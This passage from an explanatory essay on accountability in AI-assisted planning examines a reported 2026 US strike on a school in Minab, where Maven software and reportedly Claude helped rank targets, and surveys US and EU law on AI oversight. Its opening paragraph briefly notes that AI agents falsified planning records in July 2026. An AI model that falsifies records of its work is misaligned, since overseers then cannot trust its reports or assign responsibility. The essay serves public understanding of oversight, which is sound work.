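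A record still leaves important things out. It can show that the officer approved version 3, but not whether the officer read it. Approvals from tired participants in the AMBIPOM study would have looked the same as careful ones. A record also cannot prove that an AI system's stated reason was its real one. Agents can falsify records, as some did in July 2026, so no party should be able to alter the record alone.

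The planning record leaves out any facts that nobody entered. It also isn't enough to determine how much blame each party deserves, since that depends on what each should have known or asked.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Counts differ, and Iranian state media put the total at 168. The school stood on land that once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that the school had its own walls and entrances by about 2017.

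US planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from more than 150 inputs and helps staff plan strikes. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven also used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications.

Most of what is known about the planning comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished Pentagon investigation. They told Bloomberg News, in a report that the Los Angeles Times carried, that the strike resulted from many small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. The site was still classified as military. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The order to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day left little time, and Maven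 cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. At Central Command, which carried out the strike, the team went from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the school. These reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether reviewers would have raised the alarm.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about out-of-date information, though it's not clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users of such tools often expect things the contract does not include. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks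 the intelligence behind a target.

Military Times reported that former military officials have also blamed people and stale data rather than AI. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself.

These statements are compatible. If the officials' account is right, the staff thought the software would catch stale data, while its maker thought this was the government's job. Everyone could then do roughly what they believed their role required, and nobody would check the data. The error resembles the double booking of team 2 in that respect, but here somebody had noticed the problem years earlier.

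O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest.

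A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council did publish its conclusions in September, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also said that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the officials' account. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

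The four questions therefore have different answers in this case. Many people and at least one database contributed to the strike. Central Command had authority over the strike, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack. The Pentagon owes the public an explanation that it has not given. The UN mission has called for full compensation for the victims, but the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility when the mission reported.

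The commanders could have stopped the strike. They could probably also have found out what the target was, since the school had its own website and commercial satellite images showed a football pitch. But someone had to check, and the process allowed minutes for work that used to take hours. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

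### What the law requires in December 2026

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether a person or a program suggested it. The UN mission concluded that the US had failed to meet this duty. American rules on AI add little to it. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it dealt with weapon systems rather than planning software.

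US law also makes it hard for victims to get compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee its Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Congress had still not passed the bill on 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

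The EU's AI Act would not cover such a strike even if a European army had planned it, because the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, for civilian uses, the bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026. The main duties for "high-risk" systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

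The postponed rules come closest to the test of whether someone can understand a plan and stop it. Once they apply, Article 26 of the Act will require organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that, until then, the general duty is to take measures that support staff's knowledge of AI, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

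If the three villages were in the EU, the depot would have to help its staff understand the AI system, and the council's staff would have to know that they were exchanging messages with an AI. A program that only booked trucks would probably not count as high-risk, but one that managed the nurses might. The United States has no comparable general law for organisations that use AI, so a court there would mostly rely on ordinary negligence and contract law.

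Neither legal system specifies which of the three parties must test a merged schedule. The officer, the council and the depot therefore have to agree in writing, before day 1, who will test it and who will compensate the people in B if nobody does.
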